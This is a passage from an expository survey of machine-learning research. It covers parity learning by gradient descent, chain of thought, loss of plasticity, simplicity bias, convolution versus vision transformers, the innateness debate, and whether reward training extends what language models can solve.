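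The difficulty also depends on the size of the hidden subset. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) reports that if the number of chosen bits k stays fixed while n grows, gradient descent on ordinary networks learns the parity from about n^(k−1) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Choosing three bits from 30 inputs gives only 4,060 candidates, so the gradient's sensitivity to the target is spread over far fewer directions.

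Yet 40 examples of a 30-bit parity almost always contain everything needed to identify the subset, however large it is. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't. Each example is then a linear equation in the unknowns sᵢ, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose there are three bits and the examples are 110 → 1, 011 → 1 and 111 → 0. They give

s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

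Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. The hidden subset therefore consists of the first and third bits. Gaussian elimination does this systematically for any number n of unknowns, in about n³ steps. Thirty random examples determine all 30 unknowns only 29% of the time, but 40 do so more than 99.9% of the time. The method needs clean labels. If a fraction of them are flipped at random, learning parity can be hard for any algorithm.

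So gradient descent on an ordinary network misses parities that another procedure finds almost immediately from the same data. Parities are also useful, since many error-correcting codes are built from them.

### A network that imitates other learners

Abbe and Sandon showed that whether gradient descent can learn parities depends on what the network looks like before training and on how many examples go into each step. Their version of stochastic gradient descent updates the weights after every example. They proved that, if the network has the right design and starting weights, this method can match any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time on polynomially many examples, to within a vanishing loss of accuracy. The designer can work out those weights in polynomial time without knowing which function the network will have to learn.

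Their network contains a fixed circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates and a bank of memory cells. The gates use units whose response is flat at the values they work with, so the gradient for their weights is always zero and training never changes them. Each memory cell stores one bit as the sign of a weight, which a gradient step can flip. In effect, the network is a computer that runs a fixed program and uses gradient descent to write to its memory.

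The circuit learns a parity by storing examples in memory. When a new input arrives, the circuit checks whether it is a combination of stored inputs. If so, it combines their labels in the same way and outputs the result. If not, it picks a random bit and outputs the opposite. If that output is wrong, the random bit must be the correct label, and the gradient step writes the input and the bit into memory. If the output is right, the error is zero and nothing changes. After about 2n examples, the memory holds enough to label every possible input.

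Abbe and Sandon's network is not practical to build. Their construction needs at least 10^79 memory cells, close to the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. They note that a different response function for the units would reduce the minimum to around a thousand, so the size is partly due to choices made for the proof. A more artificial feature is that someone must first write the better learning algorithm into the starting weights.

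They also proved that this trick is impossible for full gradient descent, which averages the gradient over all possible examples at every step, if there is a little noise. For large enough n, no network of polynomial size learns parities appreciably better than chance in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, whatever its starting weights, even when the variance of the noise is only 2^(−n/10). The theorem assumes limits on the learning rate and the size of the derivatives. With 30 bits, 2^(n/10) is only eight, so the theorem describes how the difficulty grows but does not settle the 30-bit case. The same amount of noise in the labels would not stop Gaussian elimination, because a learner could round the labels first. Averaging destroys the information because it mixes examples that a learner could have stored separately.

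Whether the training rule or the starting state limits what a network can learn depends on which rule is used. Training with noisy full gradients imposes a limit that no choice of starting weights can remove. When a network trains on single examples, the rule allows it to learn anything that any efficient learner could, and its design and starting weights determine what it fails to learn.

Starting weights can affect what a network learns even when they don't encode a computer. Abbe and colleagues studied the parity of all n bits, so there is only one possible target and no subset to find. They compared two random starts for a two-layer network, using the same noisy gradient descent. If each first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1, the network learns the function in polynomially many steps. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve, it does no better than guessing in that time. The first start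 works because, with inputs also written as +1 and −1, each hidden unit adds up n terms that are all +1 or −1. The total determines whether the number of −1 terms is odd or even, which is the right answer up to a flip that is fixed for that unit, so training only has to combine the units. The network still learns the function if noise of order 1/n is added to the starting weights.

Most networks in use start with random weights drawn from a bell curve or a similar continuous distribution. Abbe and Sandon trained one with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 pictures of a 13 × 13 grid, each labeled by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. It learned all the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination would need fewer than 200 of the pictures to find the rule. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that random starting weights are generally enough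 to make such problems infeasible for a network to learn, even with no added noise.

They don't expect the same trouble with ordinary images and sounds. A photograph's contents are related to whether it was taken outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to respond slightly to that pixel's color already, and gradient descent can strengthen the response. A parity offers no such starting point, because knowing all but one of the chosen bits doesn't help predict the answer.

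### Writing down intermediate steps

Partial credit can also come from the teacher. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks several small pictures at a time, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. They trained one network on the final answer alone for 20,000 steps. Another, which also received the correct slope of every picture, learned much faster, in 2,500 steps. With more pictures at a time, the network trained only on the final answer stopped making progress.

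Language models can carry out more steps of computation in sequence if they write out their working, or *chain of thought*, before answering. They are built on the *transformer*, a kind of network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a model answers immediately, it can perform only a fixed number of operations one after another, however long the problem. When it writes out its working, each token becomes part of its input and allows another pass through the layers.

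*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of intermediate tokens. In the table, n is the input length.

| Intermediate tokens | What some setting of the weights can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most what threshold circuits of fixed depth can compute, which probably excludes following some finite-state machines (devices that change state with each symbol they read) |
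| About log n | Slightly more at best, and probably still not whether a one-way route connects two points on a map |
| About n | Every finite-state machine |
| About n² | Whether a one-way route connects two points |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The word "probably" marks claims that depend on conjectures most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The positive results also assume a small change to the way a transformer rescales numbers and an idealized form of attention, the operation by which it draws on earlier tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is likely impractical. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without chain of thought inside the class in the first row, while those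 with an unlimited chain can simulate any Turing machine.

These results concern expressivity, which was never the obstacle for a hidden parity of 30 bits, since one hidden layer can represent it. Kim and Suzuki asked whether intermediate steps make such a parity easier to learn. They split the parity of k hidden bits into a tree of two-bit parities. With eight hidden bits, four steps combine them in pairs, two more combine the results, and a seventh gives the answer. A one-layer transformer has to learn which two earlier values to combine at each step. They proved that if training supplies the correct earlier values, slightly more than n² examples and a single gradient step are enough to learn any hidden subset of n input bits. The gradient for the two relevant positions is of order 1/n², and the gradients for all the others are smaller, which distinguishes the right pair. With 64 input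 bits, there are 2,016 possible pairs for the first step, compared with 2^64 subsets for the whole problem.

When the network has to build on its own intermediate values, early mistakes spoil all later steps. Kim and Suzuki added a filter that sets later steps to zero until the earlier ones produce informative values. The network then learns the tree one level at a time, which takes log₂ k updates for k hidden bits, or five updates for 32 bits.

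They also trained four versions on 100,000 random strings of 64 bits with up to 32 hidden bits. The version trained only on final answers did no better than guessing, and neither did a version that learned from the intermediate answers without the correct earlier values or the filter. This second version improved at the intermediate steps for a while, but its final answers didn't, because the last step is informative only once all the others are right. The versions with the correct earlier values or the filter solved the problem.

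Much of the gain comes from information the teacher supplies. Even with the filter, training compares every intermediate value with the correct one, and only someone who already knows the hidden subset can produce the correct values. The network also has two-bit parity built in as a fixed function, so it never has to learn exclusive-or.

Later work has extended the positive results without removing this dependence. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent with correct intermediate steps teaches a one-layer transformer to compute the parity of a whole string, a task with no subset to find. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a much broader result that Malach proved in 2024. Even a series of simple linear models that predict one token after another can learn any function that a computer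 can calculate efficiently, given examples with suitable steps written out. This is a counterpart to Abbe and Sandon's theorem, except that the missing algorithm is in the training data rather than the starting weights.

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that learning to reproduce whole chains of thought takes about as many examples as learning the rule for a single next token, so long chains don't require many more examples. The examples contain enough information to learn the rule, but gradient descent may still fail to extract it.

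Training by reward can fail when the learner isn't shown the intermediate steps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) argues that this happens with a chain of three-bit parities, even after training on demonstrations, because the chance of finding a complete correct chain is exponentially small. Revealing part of the solution turns the next three-bit parity into a two-bit one, which can be learned from a number of examples roughly proportional to the length of the input.

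### Networks that stop learning

A network's current weights are the starting point for whatever it learns next, so earlier training can also limit what it can find. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested this by training networks on long series of tasks (*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, *Nature*, 2024). A network loses plasticity when it loses the ability to learn new things. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, a better-known problem in which a network does badly on old tasks after learning new ones.

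Their main test used ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. They paired up its 1,000 classes, which gives about half a million possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained a network with 250 passes through 1,200 pictures and tested it on 200 others. The network kept its weights from one task to the next. Since the pairs came in random order, later tasks were no harder than early ones. Networks classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Changing the step size, the network design or the training method affected when the decline began, but performance still declined severely across a wide range of choices.

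In a second test, the number of classes rose from five to 100, five at a time, and the network always trained on all the classes so far. Dohare and colleagues compared it with a network that started afresh at each stage. Earlier training improved accuracy at first but began to reduce it after 40 classes, and with all 100 classes the accuracy was 5% lower than that of the fresh network. Both networks had trained on the same pictures, so the difference came from their weights at the start of the last stage.

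The decline was worse for a simulated four-legged robot trained to walk using rewards. Even on a floor that never changed, its performance rose for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. A learner's actions affect the data it learns from, so it may face new conditions as its behavior changes, even in a constant environment.

Many of the networks' units had stopped responding to almost any input, others had become near copies of one another, and in several tests the weights had grown large. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, adds one operation to ordinary training. It keeps a running score for each unit, based on the size of the unit's output multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights. Every so often it takes the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights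 to zero, so that the change doesn't disturb what the network already computes. New units are exempt for a while, since they would otherwise have the lowest score and be replaced again immediately. In the test with 100 classes, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity in that test and gave the best results on the series of paired classes.

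Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not enough for sustained learning, which also needs a random component. Their results only partly support this. On the paired classes, a simple, non-random penalty on large weights kept performance improving over at least 5,000 tasks. But the networks in the test with 100 classes already had such a penalty and still declined. With the robot, the penalty kept the weights so small that the robot could not settle on a good way of walking. Larger networks lost less plasticity in a test that needed less computation and used scrambled pictures of digits, but even those with 10,000 units per layer lost some. Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models, for which a single training run costs millions of dollars.

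The remedy is still under study. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) applies it to robots that learn from each observation as it arrives, and changes the score to favor units that still have room to respond. It also evaluates layer normalization, which rescales the values within a layer. Earlier work had found that layer normalization preserves plasticity, but Dohare and colleagues had found that normalization worsened the loss of plasticity in their tests.

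## Built-in structure against more data

When gradient descent fits a network to its training data, an enormous number of other functions usually fit the data equally well. With seven yes-or-no inputs there are 128 possible cases, and after a network has trained on 64 of them, 2^64 functions still fit. Nearly all of those functions do about as well as guessing on the other 64 cases, but trained networks often do much better.

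### Random weights and simple functions

Part of the explanation lies in the network before training starts. Take a perceptron with seven inputs and no constant term, which outputs 1 when its weighted sum is above zero, and give it random weights that are as likely to be negative as positive. All seven weights will be negative one time in 128, and the perceptron will then output 0 for every input. A random pick from all 2^128 yes-or-no functions of seven inputs would give "always 0" about once in 3 × 10^38 tries. The perceptron computes this function so often because any seven negative weights produce it, whatever their sizes. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that such a perceptron is much more likely to compute simple functions than complex ones. The same paper finds a stronger bias in a network with a hidden layer, which can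 compute far more functions.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this bias in a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, which can compute almost all of the 2^128 possible functions. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. When they ranked the functions by frequency, the one at rank r had a probability close to 1/(89r), so the most common came up about 1% of the time and the hundredth about once in 9,000 draws. If this pattern continues down to the rarest function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can show only about the first ten directly. The rest is extrapolation. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could greatly shorten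 their lists of 128 outputs.

A bias towards simple functions does not favor every simple function. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) shows that random networks tend to compute functions whose output stays the same even when many inputs change, and notes that this makes some simple functions unlikely. Parity over a chosen set of bits is a likely example, because a very short program can compute it, but its output flips whenever any one of those bits flips.

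In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied this bias to test whether it is what makes networks generalize. They used a ten-layer network, again with seven inputs, and drew its starting weights from a bell curve that was either narrow or eight times as wide. A wider curve weakens the bias toward simple functions in this kind of network. They trained each version on 64 of the 128 cases until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the rest, and repeated this from 1,000 random starts. On simple targets, the network with the narrow start made far fewer errors. It usually settled on a function simpler than the target, while the network with the wide start usually settled on a more complex one. On very complex targets, both did badly. For comparison, a learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit the training cases did no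 better than guessing on any target.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the wide start made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This bias was still too weak because complex functions are so numerous. Roughly 2^K functions have a complexity of K bits. If each has a probability proportional to 2^−K, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the probability instead halved only with every two extra bits, a function with 20 more bits of complexity would be about a thousand times less likely than a simpler one. But there would be about a million times as many such functions, so together they would come up about a thousand times as often. The two factors nearly canceled with the narrow start, but with the wide start random weights mostly gave complex functions, and training couldn't overcome this.

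Mingard and colleagues could also predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be. They multiplied the probability that random weights produce a function of a given complexity by the probability that such a function fits the training examples. Neither number involves gradient descent, so in this experiment most of the preference for simple functions came from the network's design and starting weights, and the training rule added little. An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports that networks with more widely spread starting weights also did worse on handwritten digits and small photographs. It cautions that simplicity is only one of many biases networks probably have, and that progress with models such as GPT-4 likely depends on others.

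### Hard restrictions and soft preferences

In another test, Mingard and colleagues excluded every function above a set level of complexity. When this cap was lower than the complexity of the target, the learners usually couldn't fit the training data. When it was higher, the random picker made steadily more errors as the cap rose, because it had more wrong functions to choose from. The error of the network with the narrow start hardly changed, because it seldom settled on the extra functions.

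Wilson calls a cap of this kind a restriction bias and the network's own tendency a *soft inductive bias*. Under his bound on the true error rate, a hypothesis with a prior of 2^−10 needs about 500 examples for a given guarantee, while one with a prior of 2^−1000 needs about 35,000. A hypothesis the designer has excluded has a prior of zero, so no number of examples can provide that guarantee.

Soft biases seem to work nearly as well as hard restrictions even when the restrictions are correct. Wilson describes work by Marc Finzi and colleagues on molecules, whose properties don't change when they are rotated. A network with a soft bias toward treating rotated molecules alike did as well as one constrained to do so, and it learned the symmetry almost perfectly from very little data. On problems where the symmetry was only approximate or absent, the network with the soft bias did much better.

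*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate about language models, argues that the hard limits of a large network's hypothesis space matter less than the soft constraints within it. Two of the critics, Rawski and Heinz, doubt that the contrast between hard and soft constraints makes sense. With a fixed amount of data, the two can have the same effect. A preference that would take a trillion examples to overturn works like a prohibition for a learner that will only see a million. The difference appears when the amount of data can grow, because the learner could then see enough examples to overturn the preference.

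### Convolution and the vision transformer

Image-recognition networks are the best-known test of how much a built-in assumption helps. A *convolutional network* uses the same small grid of weights to compute a weighted sum at every position in the picture. A 3 × 3 grid has nine weights, whereas a layer connecting every pixel of a 224 × 224 picture to every unit of an equally large output would have about 2.5 billion. Using so few weights assumes that nearby pixels should be combined first and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Wilson uses such networks as his main example of a hard restriction.

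A *vision transformer* relies much less on these assumptions. It cuts the picture into patches, often 16 pixels square, and processes them the way a language model processes words. It can combine information from any of the patches from the first layer. Each patch has a set of adjustable numbers for its position, but before training these don't indicate which patches are neighbors. The design still assumes a little about pictures, because it cuts them into squares and applies some of the same operations to each patch separately.

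In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) compared transformers with convolutional networks on random subsets of a Google collection of 303 million labeled pictures. They paired networks that took similar amounts of computation and tested how well a simple classifier could use each network's output after seeing a few examples of each class. The transformer did much worse than the convolutional network with 9 million training pictures, but better with 90 million or more. A larger pair of networks showed the same reversal.

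The transformers had learned some of what convolution builds in. After training, nearby patches had similar position numbers, as did patches in the same row or column. Some parts of the early layers drew only on nearby patches, much as a convolutional layer does, while others drew on most of the picture. Wilson cites a later finding that trained vision transformers can respond more consistently to shifted pictures than convolutional networks, which lose some consistency in practice because sampling an image too coarsely introduces errors.

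Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that large-scale training "trumps inductive bias". But the amount of data transformers need to overtake convolutional networks depends on how they are trained and designed. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the same training settings for every subset and added nothing to help the transformers on the small ones. According to *ViT-5* (2026), better training methods later allowed plain vision transformers to match up-to-date convolutional networks with about the same computation. Combining convolution with attention also reduces the need for data. A network of this kind, described in *CoAtNet* (2021), classified 88.56% of ImageNet test pictures correctly. The best transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues had reached 88.55% after training on 23 times as many pictures. *IBiT* (2025) gave a transformer adjustable masks that imitate convolution, and it became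 significantly more accurate on small data sets.

If a hard restriction holds a network back once data are plentiful, convolutional networks should fall behind at the largest scale. That they do was a common view in 2022, but *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) disputed it. Its modernized convolutional design, ConvNeXt, equaled or beat similar-sized transformers of a popular type after training on a large data set. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on a much larger set of about 4 billion pictures. The table compares the best of these networks with published transformers trained on a slightly smaller version of the same collection. The computing figures are estimates for one type of Google chip, on which the convolutional network ran particularly well.

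| Network | Design | Training cost (chip-core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The restriction did no visible harm even with 4 billion pictures, presumably because the assumption behind it is nearly true of photographs. Smith and colleagues found no strong evidence that transformers perform better in a fair comparison, though they grant that transformers have practical advantages, such as using similar components for pictures and text.

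Transformers have nevertheless become the usual choice for the largest vision systems. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a family of networks, the largest of which is a vision transformer with 6.7 billion weights. The family's convolutional networks were trained to imitate this transformer and are meant for devices with limited computing power. The largest convolutional network needs about a fifth of the computation of a transformer with 1.5 times as many weights, but scores 47.8 against the transformer's 54.9 on a test of labeling every pixel in an image. Both were trained to imitate the 6.7-billion-weight transformer, so the comparison doesn't show how well a convolutional network of that size would do.

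The order can also reverse from one task to another. *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026) used networks from the same family to find changes between satellite pictures, and the convolutional network beat a transformer with four times as many weights. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) concluded that pretraining and distillation (training one network to imitate another) mattered more than the kind of network used for recognizing cell types under a microscope.

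### What AlphaZero had built in

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers on chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but more general methods overtook those programs as computing became cheaper. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and thought designers should build these in and let the system discover the rest. Smith and colleagues say their results reinforce his lesson, since computation and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs.

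The psychologist Gary Marcus had argued for more built-in structure a year earlier. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, examined the strongest case for the other side, a series of game programs from the company DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, and its makers wrote that it started "*tabula rasa*", as a blank slate. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Marcus pointed out how much the programmers had supplied:

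- the rules of each game and the layout of its board;
- Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by exploring many possible sequences of moves and keeping statistics on how they turn out;
- convolutional layers, which treat a pattern of stones alike wherever it lies on the board;
- in AlphaGo Zero, a procedure that exploits the symmetry of a Go board under rotation and reflection, which the programmers left out for chess because chess lacks that symmetry.

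DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had much less built-in structure. It received the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, but no rules and no tree search. Marcus inferred that the later programs owed part of their strength to the extra structure. He also noted that their abilities were narrower than a person's. Someone who knows Go can say whether a position is symmetrical, try to lose territory on purpose, or play on a board of a different size, and AlphaZero could do none of this without new training.

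Marcus admitted that his positive case, that AI in general needs more innate machinery, was weaker than his criticism of DeepMind, because nobody had systematically tested which kinds of built-in knowledge help across many tasks. He expected that a system able to play both board games and Atari games would need more built-in machinery than either program had. DeepMind's 2019 program MuZero counts against this. It learned its own model of each game and searched ahead with that model instead of programmed rules. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a record on a standard set of 57 Atari games. But MuZero kept the tree search and the convolutional layers, and its success with Atari suggests that tree search is a more general tool than Marcus had supposed.

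Marcus counts AlphaZero's tree search as innate machinery, while Sutton counts search as one of the two general methods. They can therefore agree on every fact about the program and still disagree about which of their views it supports.

### Who supplies the bias

In October 2017, Marcus had debated the question at New York University with Yann LeCun, who introduced convolutional networks in 1989. Marcus proposed ten things that an AI system might need from the start, including representations of objects, causality, a capacity to weigh costs against benefits, and translational invariance (recognizing a thing wherever it appears). By Marcus's account, LeCun told the moderator, David Chalmers, who had pressed him on the list, that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus found this odd because LeCun's 1989 paper had concluded that networks generalize better the more knowledge is built into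 them.

Convolution builds in translational invariance, one of the ten items, so vision transformers, which don't rely on convolution, test LeCun's answer on that item. Their results support him, because they show that a network can learn to treat shifted pictures alike. But Marcus had claimed only that he would be astonished if DeepMind's programs did as well without convolution, or something like it, in a comparable amount of training time. The transformers of 2020 needed tens of millions of extra pictures to learn the invariance. Both men can be right if LeCun meant what a system could learn eventually and Marcus meant what it could learn with a given amount of training.

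Neither of them, nor Sutton, thinks a system could start with nothing. Marcus describes a mind as a function of its innate algorithms, innate ways of representing things, innate knowledge, and experience. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem to show that a mind needs some innate algorithms. In *5 myths about learning and innateness* (2022), he adds that if every learning mechanism had to be learned, the result would be an infinite regress, so anyone who believes in learning already accepts at least one innate mechanism. Sutton would build in search and learning, and even a blank slate in Marcus's sense would have a rule for adjusting its weights.

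They disagree about how specific the built-in part should be and where the rest should come from. Many machine-learning researchers distrust hand-written knowledge. Tom Dietterich told Marcus that most of them find symbolic rules too heavy-handed for a plausible theory of general intelligence, however useful the rules are in engineering. Marcus replies that building in less is not better in itself, and that success with little built in on one kind of task doesn't show that the same amount would be enough for others.

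Their more recent statements concern the source of the knowledge as much as its amount. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, Sutton said that large language models use a great deal of human knowledge as well as computation, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. A system can therefore depend heavily on human knowledge from its data even if nobody writes any into its design. The labels on the 303 million pictures also supplied human knowledge in this way. LeCun, in a post of August 2025, proposed hard-wiring an AI system's objectives and safety limits, which he compared to the instincts and drives of animals. This is compatible with what he said in 2017, since a system can have fixed goals and still learn all its knowledge of the world. Marcus argued in an essay of June 2025 that language models lack explicit and lasting models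 of the world, which programmers routinely build into conventional software.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much more data a system needs when it lacks a given built-in element. Researchers can measure this by removing one element at a time, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues in effect did for convolution. Nobody has comparable figures for most of Marcus's list, and whether more data can replace built-in structure may depend on how much harm mistakes do during learning. A vision transformer can misclassify millions of pictures in training without harm, but a baby ibex on a cliff face, Marcus's example, may not survive the experiences it would need to learn from.

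## Whether learning from reward can go beyond what a model already does

Reward can strengthen only behavior that has occurred. How much this limits learning has become a practical question with language models. Developers first train a network to predict text, which produces a *base model*. They then often train it further by reward on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known examples. This second stage makes a model much more accurate, but researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

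### How the training works

For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. They differ because the model gives every possible next token a probability and a sampler picks one at random. A checking program then gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, compares each answer with the rest of its group by calculating an *advantage*:

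advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. For every answer, the training rule calculates the change in the weights that would make that answer more likely. It multiplies each change by the answer's advantage and adds up the results, which makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The slightly altered model then writes answers to the next problem, again without being shown a correct solution.

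If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the average. This makes every advantage 0 (programmers add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero), so the changes sum to zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model is therefore least likely to learn from the problems it most needs to learn from. A group in which every answer is correct has no effect either.

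If the model solves a problem with probability p and writes G independent answers, the chance that the group contains both correct and wrong ones is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

If a model solves a problem one time in 10, a group of 16 answers has an 81% chance of including a correct one. If it solves the problem one time in 10,000, the chance is 0.16%, so the problem affects training in about one of every 625 groups.

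The argument covers only what a model learns from reward on a single problem. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so practice on easier ones can raise its success rate on a hard one. The argument also assumes that the checker gives no partial credit.

### More reliable answers to the same problems

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reward training lets models solve problems their base models cannot. Because a base model that fails once may succeed on another attempt, they used *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To reduce noise, they drew at least k answers for each problem and calculated how often a random k of them would include a correct one. If one of 256 answers to a problem is correct, for example, its pass@128 is one half.

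The table follows one of their models, Qwen2.5-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba, as it trained on 2,000 competition problems. All scores are percentages.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
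| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After learning from reward, the model was about four times as likely to solve a training problem on the first attempt, but it solved slightly fewer of the problems when given 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, using models with up to 32 billion weights. Base models solved fewer problems than their trained versions at first, but usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one base model solved 23 when given many attempts. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

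AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so some successes could be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the problems that a model had solved in less than 5% of its attempts. The base model produced at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing is much less of a worry in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

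A smaller model can learn more from a stronger model than from reward. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and it beat its base model at every value of k. A network of that size could therefore represent abilities the base model lacked, and gradient descent could find them when the training data contained the right solutions.

Programs such as AlphaZero began with random play and improved far beyond it. Yue and colleagues suggest that learning from reward works differently for language models because there are vastly more possible texts than moves in a board game. A language model that started from random text would almost never earn a reward. Training therefore has to start from a base model that can already produce some answers worth rewarding, but nearly all the answers the model then generates resemble what the base model would have written.

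### Zero and tiny probabilities

A language model calculates each token's probability with a formula that never gives zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that every finite text therefore has some chance of appearing. Even a model that picked tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write any given 100-token solution about once in 10^500 attempts. If going beyond the base model meant making an impossible text possible, no training could do it. The disagreement must be about how small the original chance was, and Yue and colleagues rely on base models succeeding within 128 or 1,024 attempts.

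A test's sampling method can still give some solutions a probability of exactly zero. At each step, Yue and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together had 95% of the probability, which is common practice. A solution that required any token outside that group could not appear, however many attempts they allowed.

Even if a model fails every attempt, its chance of success may not be negligible. Cai and colleagues calculate that after 256 independent failures, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1.2%, or one in 86.

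A fall in pass@k can be misleading too. Wang, Li and colleagues (*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, 2026) attribute it to training that makes a model nearly certain to solve some problems but less likely to solve others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems once in 50 attempts, and training raises the success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to one in 1,000 on the other. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 61%. The model can still solve the second problem, but it needs about 20 times as many attempts. Most users would prefer the trained model, because without an answer checker they can't pick the correct answer out of 256.

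### Longer training

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that reward training expands what a model can solve if it continues long enough. Their method, ProRL, uses several measures to keep a model's answers varied during a long run. One penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference model. They replace the reference model from time to time so that the trained model can keep changing. They applied ProRL to a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

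Wu and colleagues compared two versions of the ProRL-trained model with the starting model, allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some problems. Four of the eight people who wrote the ProRL paper also worked on this test. Of about 3,400 problems, the later version solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it does not explain this imbalance.

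The results varied by task. On a hard set of graph-coloring puzzles, the first ProRL version solved 96% at the first attempt and the starting model only 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model still solved more than the starting model at the largest number of attempts tried. On a task that involved counting animals' legs, the ProRL model solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30%, compared with 40%.

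Liu and colleagues had argued that reward training adds most in subjects that base models have practiced less than mathematics. The results give this some support, since 39 of the 48 newly solved problems were outside mathematics. But 113 of the 175 lost problems were also outside mathematics.

Further training does not always cause these losses. Wu and colleagues compared reward training with training on worked solutions, using the same base model and set of problems. Training on worked solutions did not reduce the share of problems solved within 256 attempts on any of six tests, while reward training reduced it on four. On one of the six, the reward-trained model scored higher on the first attempt (41% against 36%) but solved fewer problems within 256 attempts (55% against 67%).

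### Practicing the parts

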